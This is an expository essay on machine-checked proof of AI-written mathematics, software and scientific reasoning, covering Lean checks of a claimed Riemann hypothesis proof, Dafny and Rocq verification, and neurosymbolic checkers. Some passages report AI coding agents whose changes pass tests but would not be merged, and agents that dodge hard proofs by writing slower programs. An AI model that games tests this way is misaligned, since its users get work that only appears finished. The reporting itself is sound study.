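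Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. In *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, he writes that there is essentially nothing new about the mathematics in Anthropic's work, as he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. He was excited by what the work implied for other papers. He argues that if agents can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, they can also find arguments that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

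In November Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents and general-purpose tools, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that this took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long as the earlier one. The agents' task was easier than the first team's because they started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

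By then AI systems were also formalising new results. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that breaks down when an outside force acts on the fluid. A Lean proof accompanied the announcement.

### Four questions for a Lean proof

A company that announces a theorem as "checked in Lean" leaves others to find out what that means. In November Buzzard set out four questions to ask, above all when an AI system wrote the code. Xena explains the first two at length, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises all four with the tools for the last two. As a procedure, they run as follows:

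1. **Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Find the main theorem in the code and compare it with the theorem in the paper, including any definitions that are not in Mathlib. A person who knows both Lean and the subject has to do this. A small slip, such as allowing zero in Fermat's Last Theorem, can change the meaning.
2. **Does the code compile?** Run Lean on all of it, in a sandbox that keeps the code away from other files, because a Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs.
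3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Put the statement in a separate file, the challenge, with "sorry" in place of a proof. A program called `comparator` then tests whether the AI system's code, the solution, proves the same statement with the same definitions. Its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's index of packages, shows that the user also lists the axioms that the solution may use.
4. **Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** Run other kernels on it, written by different people. `comparator` has a "paranoid" mode that does this.

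The first question can take a person anywhere from a minute to several weeks to answer, depending on the definitions. For the other three, someone only has to run programs. Buzzard noted on 12 November that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release, though he had no reason to expect failures.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

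Eight days later, on 20 November 2026, mathematicians got a much more important proof to try the questions on, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge published no paper with it, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is far too long for mathematicians to check by reading.

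Loeffler and Stoll added the formal statement to Mathlib well before anyone had a proof, and they describe how in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1, where the function has no proper value, nor one of the known exceptions, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted this statement to suit the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used with the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

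Sutherland was the first to compile the code independently. His log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers five main theorems, one of which extends the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. It gives these finishing times for 20 November:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel, run again on every file | All accepted | about 18:17 |
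| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted | 19:05 |
| con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted | 21:19 |
| con-leche's comparison of statements | All five theorems match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean | All files accepted | about 21:55 |

The theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two checkers gave no result because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof. No checker rejected any part of the proof, so neither problem counts against it.

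Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code next, according to Torres, and dozens of others followed. By 21 November Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo had also run four checks on his university's servers without an error, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

That day the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" and answering each of Buzzard's questions. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a data file listing every definition and term. Both `comparator` and con-leche had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own, and several kernels written in different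 programming languages had accepted the export. The export contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could have interfered with those checks. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

These checks were independent in most important ways. Different people ran them on different machines, with kernels that don't share code. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people use several kernels because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. Every check relied on Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, so a mistake there would have affected them all. But the definition is short and had been open to inspection for well over a year. The mathematical community had certified the proof in about a day, before anyone understood it.

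### Can ordinary mathematicians afford to check?

Some of these proofs are too large for most people to check on their own computers. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his machine quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof still took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. It is awkward for an independent checker to have to borrow a computer from the company whose work he is checking. If only companies and rich universities can run the kernel, everyone else has to trust them, much as readers of a journal trust its referees.

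One reply is that only some people need to compile the proof, which is the step that takes the most computing power. Anyone else can download the exported proof and run a kernel on it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland gives instructions for doing this with con-leche, which needs about 50 GB of memory and took less than four minutes on 64 threads. That is too much for most laptops, but many university departments have a suitable machine, and others can rent one. The export comes with a digital fingerprint, so people can confirm they are all checking the same file.

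AI systems can also shorten the proofs. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new version of the Riemann proof, written with Claude, that covers the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. This is less than half a percent of the original length and much shorter than the formal Kepler proof. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels accepted the new version, though the full run took five hours.

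So the objection has some force for a very large proof on the day of its release, and much less once someone has exported or shortened it. Most people will still take somebody else's word for the verdict, but for the Riemann hypothesis they can choose among dozens of people who ran the checks. Anyone who doubts them all can repeat the checks without understanding the proof.

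## The view that proof should replace reading: software

People could also stop reading most AI-written code if they read its specification and had a proof checker verify the code against it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI makes such proofs less work to write and more necessary. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer the proved code to handwritten code.

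Most programs have no precise statement of what they should do, so somebody has to write one before the program can be proved correct. Mathematicians mostly avoid this difficulty because they can usually state the theorem they want proved.

### Proving a small program correct

A specification has two main parts. A *precondition* states what must be true of the input, and a *postcondition* states what the program guarantees about the output. The following program returns the largest element of a list of whole numbers. It is in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their proofs.

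```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> m >= a[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |a| && m == a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

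The `requires` line is the precondition that the list `a` has at least one element, because an empty list has no largest one. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions that the result `m` is no smaller than any element and that `m` is in the list.

If the specification required only that `m` is no smaller than any element, Dafny would accept a program that returns the largest element plus one. Given the list 3, 8, 5, that program would return 9, which is no smaller than 3, 8 or 5. If the specification required only that `m` is in the list, Dafny would accept a program that always returns the first element. Only the largest element meets both conditions.

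The list can have any length, so a verifier can't follow the loop through every case. The author therefore supplies *loop invariants*, which are true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here they say that `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements. From the code and the invariants, Dafny generates *proof obligations*, which together imply that the program is correct:

1. The invariants hold at the start. The program has looked at one element, and `m` is that element.
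2. Each round preserves them. If the next element is larger than `m`, it becomes the new `m`, which is then larger than everything before it. Otherwise `m` is still the largest.
3. They give the postconditions at the end. The loop stops when `i` equals the length of the list, so "the first `i` elements" are the whole list.
4. The loop stops, because `i` grows by one each round and can't pass the length of the list.
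5. The program never reads outside the list. The precondition guarantees that `a[0]` exists, and the loop reads `a[i]` only while `i` is less than the length.

Dafny passes these obligations to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that would make a statement false. For the second obligation, the solver looks for a list and values of `i` and `m` that satisfy the invariants before a round and violate them after it. If it shows that no such values exist, the obligation is proved. Sometimes it stops without an answer, and the author has to add intermediate steps or a better invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most developers have never learned the logic this requires.

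In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) see an advantage for outsiders in using the proof assistant Lean rather than Verus, a solver-based tool for verifying Rust programs. Anyone can re-check a Lean proof from the file alone, but nobody can re-check a Verus verdict outside Verus.

### What tests miss

Suppose the loop above started at `i = 2` and so skipped the second element. The program would still give the right answer unless that element was larger than all the others. A test with the list 8, 3, 5 would pass, but one with 3, 8, 5 would fail. Dafny would reject the program whichever lists the author had tested, because the invariants would not always hold at the start.

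*AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that a test checks particular values, while a specification covers every valid input. Programmers can't cover every input by running more tests. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ lists of just two 32-bit numbers, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

Several studies have measured how much code passes its tests without being good enough. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a benchmark with about 80 times as many tests as the standard one, and models' scores fell by up to 28.9%. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies found similar gaps when people, rather than extra tests, judged the code.

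In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing changes was ready to merge. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

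Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tests accept only one particular implementation, and others check for features that were not in the task description.

Code changes still need fixes after people merge them. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the people's, though the same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes. Newer agents may do better. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, writes that the AI-written fixes for his project went from flatly wrong to roughly right within about a year.

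These results support Kleppmann only in part. A proof would have caught code that gave wrong answers on untested inputs, if the specification covered those inputs. Maintainers also reject changes for poor style, missing documentation or a design that doesn't fit the project, and a program with any of these faults can still meet its specification.

One advantage of tests is that they run the actual program on an actual machine, whereas a proof is about a mathematical model of both, which may leave something out.

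### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Before AI systems could write proofs, proving software correct took too much work for most projects. The standard example is seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 435 lines of verified code per person-year. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input, and experts first spent years working on the specification.

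In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed how much less work it now takes to formally verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

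Anthropic started from the 239 *fuzz tests* that the libraries already had, so nobody had to write a detailed specification for each library. A fuzz test is a small program that runs a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs of that size, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

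The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the parts of a library that the test program can reach. Other functions in the same library may still crash.
- It doesn't say that the output is right. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, unless the test happened to check the picture.
- The theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or servers use. A compiler produces different machine code for other processors.
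- The model assumes a single thread, a fixed memory budget and a particular description of how Linux behaves. It leaves out dynamic linking, in which a program loads other code as it starts, and faulty hardware.
- Claude patched some libraries before proving them. The theorem then holds for the patched version, so people who still use the old one don't benefit.

A program that never crashes can still be wrong in many ways. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines *logic bugs* as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment program may charge a customer twice without causing a memory error.

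Even so, seL4's developers would have needed centuries to cover this much code. Attempting the proofs was also useful because it exposed bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It says the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

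Claude also proved some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. To test that description, Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, and they agreed 99.95% of the time. They differed on about 850 programs, all of them known edge cases according to OpenNET.

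Other companies are extending the method to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does as it runs one program on a 64-bit x86 processor, the type in most servers. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. But x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, and a longer model gives people more to check.

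### AI systems that write the code and the proof

AI systems have become much better at benchmarks for verified code, or "vericoding", within a year or so. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model solved 76.4% of a set of small tasks in Dafny and 30.7% in Verus. The table shows three benchmarks that researchers used in 2026. Their tasks differ, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Benchmark | What the AI system writes | Earlier best | Best in 2026 |
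|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proof for small functions | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| VeriContest | Proof for given code and specification | 13.95% at the first attempt | All 1,007, with repeated attempts |
| Vero | Code and proof for whole repositories | None | 27 of 43 |

*VeriContest* (2026) takes its problems from programming competitions. In May its creators found that GPT-5.5 could write correct code for 92% of them, but could prove only 14% of the given programs correct at the first attempt. By October Serbanuta and colleagues had solved every problem with Claude Opus 5.5, which could revise its proofs in response to Lean's errors. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. For a problem about putting the digits of a number in reverse order, Opus 5.5 found a suitable loop invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes,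 so developers may no longer need to learn to write invariants.

But it didn't have to write the specifications, which GPT-5.5 had managed for only 48% of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues also had to translate the specifications and the code before Lean could use them. They compared the translated programs with the originals on 19,555 test cases and found no differences, but the test cases came from only 105 of the 1,007 problems.

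CLEVER also scores the specification, which the AI system writes from an English description and must prove equivalent to a hidden reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. An AI system that correctly understood a problem with a wrong reference would fail it. On problems with sound references and components, the best system succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. This figure relies partly on the systems' own judgment that their specifications were valid, though Sosso and colleagues inspected the best system's work.

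Whole repositories are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the required functions and specifications for 43 software projects, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent in August wrote code and proved every specification for 27 projects. Ten projects were beyond every agent, even when the agents received finished code and only had to prove it correct. Agents tended to work on each specification separately, but they needed to build a library of lemmas that many proofs could share.

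Agents sometimes avoided a difficult proof by writing a simpler program. That is legitimate, since the simpler program meets the same specification, and it may be easier to read. But it may be much slower, and a specification with no speed requirement allows that.

### Where bugs remain in verified systems

The best-known study of bugs in verified software, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), examined three systems that coordinate several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that had been proved correct. Most were at the interfaces between verified and unverified code, where the system sends messages over a network or saves data to disk, and the rest were in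 the specifications and the verification tools.

The program that finds a list's largest element shows how an interface can fail. When verified code calls it, Dafny requires a proof that the list isn't empty. An ordinary script can pass it an empty list without that check, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

A model can also make assumptions that don't hold in the real world. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook describes looking into collision-avoidance software while working on Amazon's drones. The verified software was guaranteed to work if, for example, two aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. He points out that nobody would need collision avoidance if everything flew so perfectly.

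An AI system that writes a model of a program by reading its code can misread the code. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers partly by holding votes. The real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one, but an AI-written model kept both, so a proof about that model would not be a proof about ZooKeeper. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code mechanically instead, because fixing one faulty rule in a translator corrects the translation of every program that uses the rule.

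Readers can also overestimate how much of a system the proof covers. In October 2025 two companies announced that they would verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

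None of this makes proof worse than review, which can miss the same bugs and many others. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that proving critical parts of a blockchain correct exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The bugs in the 2017 study were concentrated in a small part of each system, so people can give that part most of their attention. The researchers also built a testing tool that could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

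### Which research code can people specify?

Proof suits code whose purpose people can state without describing how it works. A compiler is a good example because the compiled program should behave like the original. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a verified C compiler, among the first major successes of large-scale verification. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny, but thousands of research programs can rely on one compiler.

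Steps in a data pipeline often have simple specifications too. When a program merges two tables of patients, every patient should appear once and no measurement should end up in another patient's row. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have failed a requirement that each average cover every country in the table.

Numerical libraries are suitable but harder to verify. The obvious postcondition for a routine that solves equations is that its answer satisfies them. But computers round most decimal numbers, so the answer usually satisfies the equations only approximately. Rounding even makes the order of addition matter, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) in standard computer arithmetic. The specification therefore has to set a limit on the error, and the proof has to track the rounding through every step. Some tools cannot do this, including the one that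 Serbanuta and colleagues used. It has no model of rounded arithmetic, so they replaced a square root in one program with a version for whole numbers.

Researchers can sometimes use an older program as the specification. If they trust a slow, simple version of a simulation, an AI system can write a fast one and prove that both always give the same result. Any mistake in the old version then carries over to the new one.

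For much other research code, nobody can write a useful specification. A scientist exploring a new dataset often writes code to find out what to ask, and changes the question after seeing the first plot. A program that detects tumours in scans should return "yes" exactly when there is a tumour, but no formula over the pixels defines a tumour. An AI system could prove that the program never crashes and that it multiplies its matrices correctly, but researchers have to run the program on scans from patients with known diagnoses to find out how often it is right.

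## The view that logic and learned models should work together outside mathematics

On this view, scientists should split an argument into assumptions, which a person approves, and deductions, which a machine checks. The assumptions include the measurements. For example, nobody can prove that a program recognises tumours, but researchers can test it on patients with known diagnoses, and software can check much of their reasoning from the results to a conclusion. An AI system can write both the assumptions and the deductions, and the person reads only the assumptions and the conclusion.

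### Why split an argument in two?

In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue that AI-driven research needs such checks because hypotheses have become easy to generate. Programs can quickly produce many formulas that fit a dataset, but a good fit doesn't show whether a formula describes a law of nature or just happens to pass close to the points. Training language models on problems with known answers doesn't solve this problem, because models sometimes reach the right answer through wrong steps.

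The paper also gives examples of the harm unchecked claims can do. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams announced that he had confirmed an effect of gravity on light that Einstein's theory predicts. Both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed, and critics used the episode to argue against Einstein for decades. A proof checker would not have caught these errors, since it takes assumptions and measurements as given. At most, it would have forced Adams to list his assumptions so that other astronomers could question them.

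Mathematicians can start from agreed axioms, but natural scientists have no agreed set. Quantum mechanics and general relativity contradict each other, which is one reason Cornelio, Ito and colleagues doubt that scientists can use Lean as widely as mathematicians do. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, avoid the problem by giving each argument its own assumptions. The scientist then has to judge whether those assumptions describe the world reasonably well and whether the conclusion answers the original question.

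Many of the assumptions are unwritten conventions. Medvedev and colleagues point out that in a gym, 40 plus 40 can make 100, because the bar weighs 20. Other assumptions connect observations with theory. Drawing ten black balls from a box doesn't prove anything about the colour of the next one. But if a researcher adds an assumption about how the colours vary from box to box, the ten draws imply a definite probability that the next ball is black, and Lean can check the calculation.

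### Testing a chatbot's answers against written rules

Amazon already sells a service that combines a language model with a solver. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe Automated Reasoning checks, which companies use to test whether a chatbot's answers follow from their written policies. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the policy, passage by passage, into variables and logical rules.
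2. People can inspect the rules, try them on examples and correct them. This step is optional.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, the service translates the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. It does this three times.
4. A solver tests whether the three translations mean the same. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three agree.
5. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises are true but the conclusion is false. If there is none, the answer is valid. Otherwise the user sees the case.

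In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission in credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of credit and come in batches of five. But anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Finally, there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

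The chatbot is right if the visitor uses no credits. A 40% discount on $37.50, plus $10, brings the price to $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. With credits, the admission rises to $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. That brings the total to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is six cents under the limit. The solver found this case, whereas two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted the chatbot's answer.

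Amazon reports "soundness" above 99% for the service. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, whereas a logician would use the word to mean that wrong approvals are impossible. They ran the service three times on each of 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so the soundness was 99.4%.

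A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and Amazon's approved very little. It approved valid answers in 169 of 1,131 decisions (14.9%) and invalid ones in ten of 558 (1.8%). When three language models judged the same answers without logic, and had to agree, they made 366 correct approvals and 30 wrong ones. Approvals were right 94.4% of the time with logic and 92.4% without it, a small difference.

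An and colleagues argue that the low approval rate is acceptable because a wrong approval can do more harm than passing a customer to a human agent. The chatbot can use the solver's counterexample to revise its answer. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the service's approval rate from 9% to 46%.

No one had corrected the rules used in the main test. In a smaller test, with 62 questions about Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting them. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44 valid answers. About a third of the questions were new to the people who made the corrections. These results suggest that human correction matters a great deal, though 62 questions are too few to show how much.

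### Testing formulas against a theory

Scientists often have to test a new result against an existing theory. AI-Descartes, an early system for this, looks for formulas in data and then compares them with axioms. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, tried it on Kepler's third law, which gives the time *p* that two bodies take to orbit each other from their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance *d* between them.

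A search program first combined these quantities, using arithmetic and square roots, into formulas that fit astronomers' measurements. A theorem prover then compared the formulas with a theory that the researchers had written as axioms:

- The bodies circle their common centre of mass, at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from it, so *m*₁*d*₁ = *m*₂*d*₂ and *d*₁ + *d*₂ = *d*.
- Gravity pulls them together with a force of *Gm*₁*m*₂/*d*², where *G* is a constant.
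- This equals the force that keeps the second body on its circle, *m*₂*d*₂*w*², where *w* is the speed of rotation.
- One orbit takes *p* = 2π/*w*.

The first axiom gives *d*₂ = *m*₁*d*/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Substituting this into the equation between the forces gives *w*² = *G*(*m*₁ + *m*₂)/*d*³, and the last axiom then gives Kepler's law:

*p* = 2π√(*d*³/(*G*(*m*₁ + *m*₂))).

The search never found a formula that followed exactly from the axioms, so the researchers used the prover to measure how far each formula was from the law that the axioms imply. For pairs of stars, choosing by fit alone would have selected a complicated combination of powers of *m*₁, *m*₂ and *d*, with errors of at most 0.15% on the data. A simpler formula, √(*d*³/(0.9967*m*₁ + *m*₂)), had errors of up to 0.53% but was much closer to the theory. In the units of that dataset, it differs from Kepler's law only in having 0.9967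 where the law has 1.

Data can also provide evidence against an axiom. In a test with measurements from atomic clocks, the researchers replaced the assumption that light has a constant speed with an assumption from older physics. None of the formulas that fit the measurements was compatible with the altered theory.

The prover often ran out of time. Of the 14 formulas the researchers tried for how gas sticks to a surface, it proved two, rejected three and did not finish the other nine, two of which had the form of a known law. The method also assumes that the theory is correct and complete, which scientists can rarely guarantee when they study something poorly understood.

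Later systems try to work with an incomplete theory. AI-Hilbert uses theory and data together from the start of its search. *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert* tests how many data points AI-Hilbert needs to recover Kepler's law when some axioms are missing. AI-Noether, the subject of *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025), looks for axioms that would explain a formula if added to the theory, though a person would still have to decide whether to believe those axioms.

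All these examples come from physics and chemistry, where scientists can write much of their theory as equations. Cory-Wright writes in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that no single framework can verify every scientific claim, because biologists may need laboratory tests and doctors may need clinical trials.

### Proofs that accept only recorded facts

Many research claims depend more on a table of data than on a theory. A language model may get a number wrong or invent one, and a proof that starts from the wrong number can still be valid. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by controlling which facts can enter a Lean proof.

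To add a fact, the language model has to request a query, such as "look up this cell" or "add up this column". An ordinary program runs the query and records the source and the result, and only that program can turn the result into an axiom. A second set of axioms, written in advance for each table, connects its cells with statements about the world, for example that a number in a certain row is the rate of a disease in Alabama. The model then writes a proof from these axioms, and Lean's kernel checks it. If the model can't find a proof, the system gives no answer. Anyone can recheck a finished proof without running the model.

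Ren tested the system on 120 unambiguous questions about tables. Given a correct formal version of each question, it answered all 120 correctly. The same model with the same tools, but without Lean, answered 114 correctly. Ren also changed some numbers in the tables so that, for instance, Mont Blanc was lower than Monte Rosa. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ordinary tools ignored the table and answered from memory in four of 20 cases with large changes and two of 20 with small ones. With Lean, it followed the table every time.

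The system would therefore certify that Monte Rosa is higher than Mont Blanc. That is the correct result for a tool that reports what a table contains, but a reader who sees only the word "verified" could believe that Monte Rosa really is higher.

When a language model also had to write the formal version of the question, Sonnet got the meaning wrong in 3.3% of cases and Claude Opus in 1.7%. Ren excludes these mistakes from the system's guarantee, along with mistakes in the axioms that interpret a table. The error rates are low, but the questions were unambiguous and each was about a single table, and most research questions are harder to state.

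### Balls in a box

Medvedev and colleagues have tested the whole arrangement, including a scientist who approves the assumptions. In their simplest task, someone draws ten balls from a box of 50 black and white balls without putting them back, and all ten are black. In similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The task is to work out how likely the next ball is to be black.

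Someone answering briefly in words would say to update the 0.75 by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but would leave out two assumptions that the calculation needs. The first is that drawn balls are not put back and each remaining ball is equally likely to be drawn next. The second specifies the full distribution of black balls across boxes, because many distributions share the same mean and standard deviation.

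Both AI agents in the experiment proposed a *beta-binomial* distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. With *s* = *a* + *b* and 50 balls in a box, the fraction of black balls has mean *a*/*s* and variance

0.75 × 0.25 × (*s* + 50) / (50 × (*s* + 1)).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it must equal 0.01. Solving for *s* gives 28.4, and a mean of 0.75 then requires *a* = 21.3 and *b* = 7.1. For this distribution, each black ball drawn adds one to *a*, so after ten the probability that the next is black is

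(21.3 + 10) / (28.4 + 10) = 313/384, or about 81.5%.

Someone in a hurry might fit the parameters as if the box held an unlimited number of balls, which gives *s* = 17.75 and a probability of about 84.0%. A reader could easily miss the difference in a paragraph of prose, but in the Lean version the number of balls is part of a stated assumption.

### Four tasks and two agents

In the other three tasks, the agents had to estimate the fish population of a lake in Finland, decide when to add salt to water so that it boils soonest, and predict how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Medvedev and colleagues gave each task to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, working separately. Each agent could search the internet and ask for more information. It proposed a model, marked the assumptions it had added, and revised its proof until Lean accepted it. A researcher then read the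 assumptions and conclusions as Lean code and either approved them or sent them back with comments.

| Task | Agent | Lean passes | Human passes | Lines in the proof | Lines a person read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | Claude | 8 | 2 | 363 | 23 |
| Balls | GPT | 6 | 2 | 289 | 24 |
| Fish | Claude | 43 | 6 | 428 | 97 |
| Fish | GPT | 2 | 2 | 207 | 39 |
| Salt | Claude | 27 | 5 | 329 | 41 |
| Salt | GPT | 14 | 5 | 273 | 27 |
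| Coffee | Claude | 16 | 1 | 115 | 25 |
| Coffee | GPT | 14 | 4 | 273 | 16 |

Both agents completed all four tasks. The researcher read at most 97 lines of any one proof, and about an eighth of the lines in all eight proofs. The researcher may have done more reading than these figures suggest, because an argument usually had to be reviewed more than once. Six readings of 97 lines would total 582 lines, more than the full 428-line proof, although earlier versions may have been shorter and a reviewer may look only at what has changed.

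Medvedev and colleagues count all eight answers as correct. For the balls, both agents got 313/384, and for the salt, both answered that adding it immediately is never slower. But for the fish, Claude's main estimate averaged about 5,875 and GPT's about 3,388. Claude's estimate fell to about 2,835 if the fish were easier to detect than assumed, and rose to about 17,000 if they were harder. Lean can confirm that each estimate follows from its assumptions, but changing those assumptions makes a sixfold difference between Claude's lowest and highest estimates.

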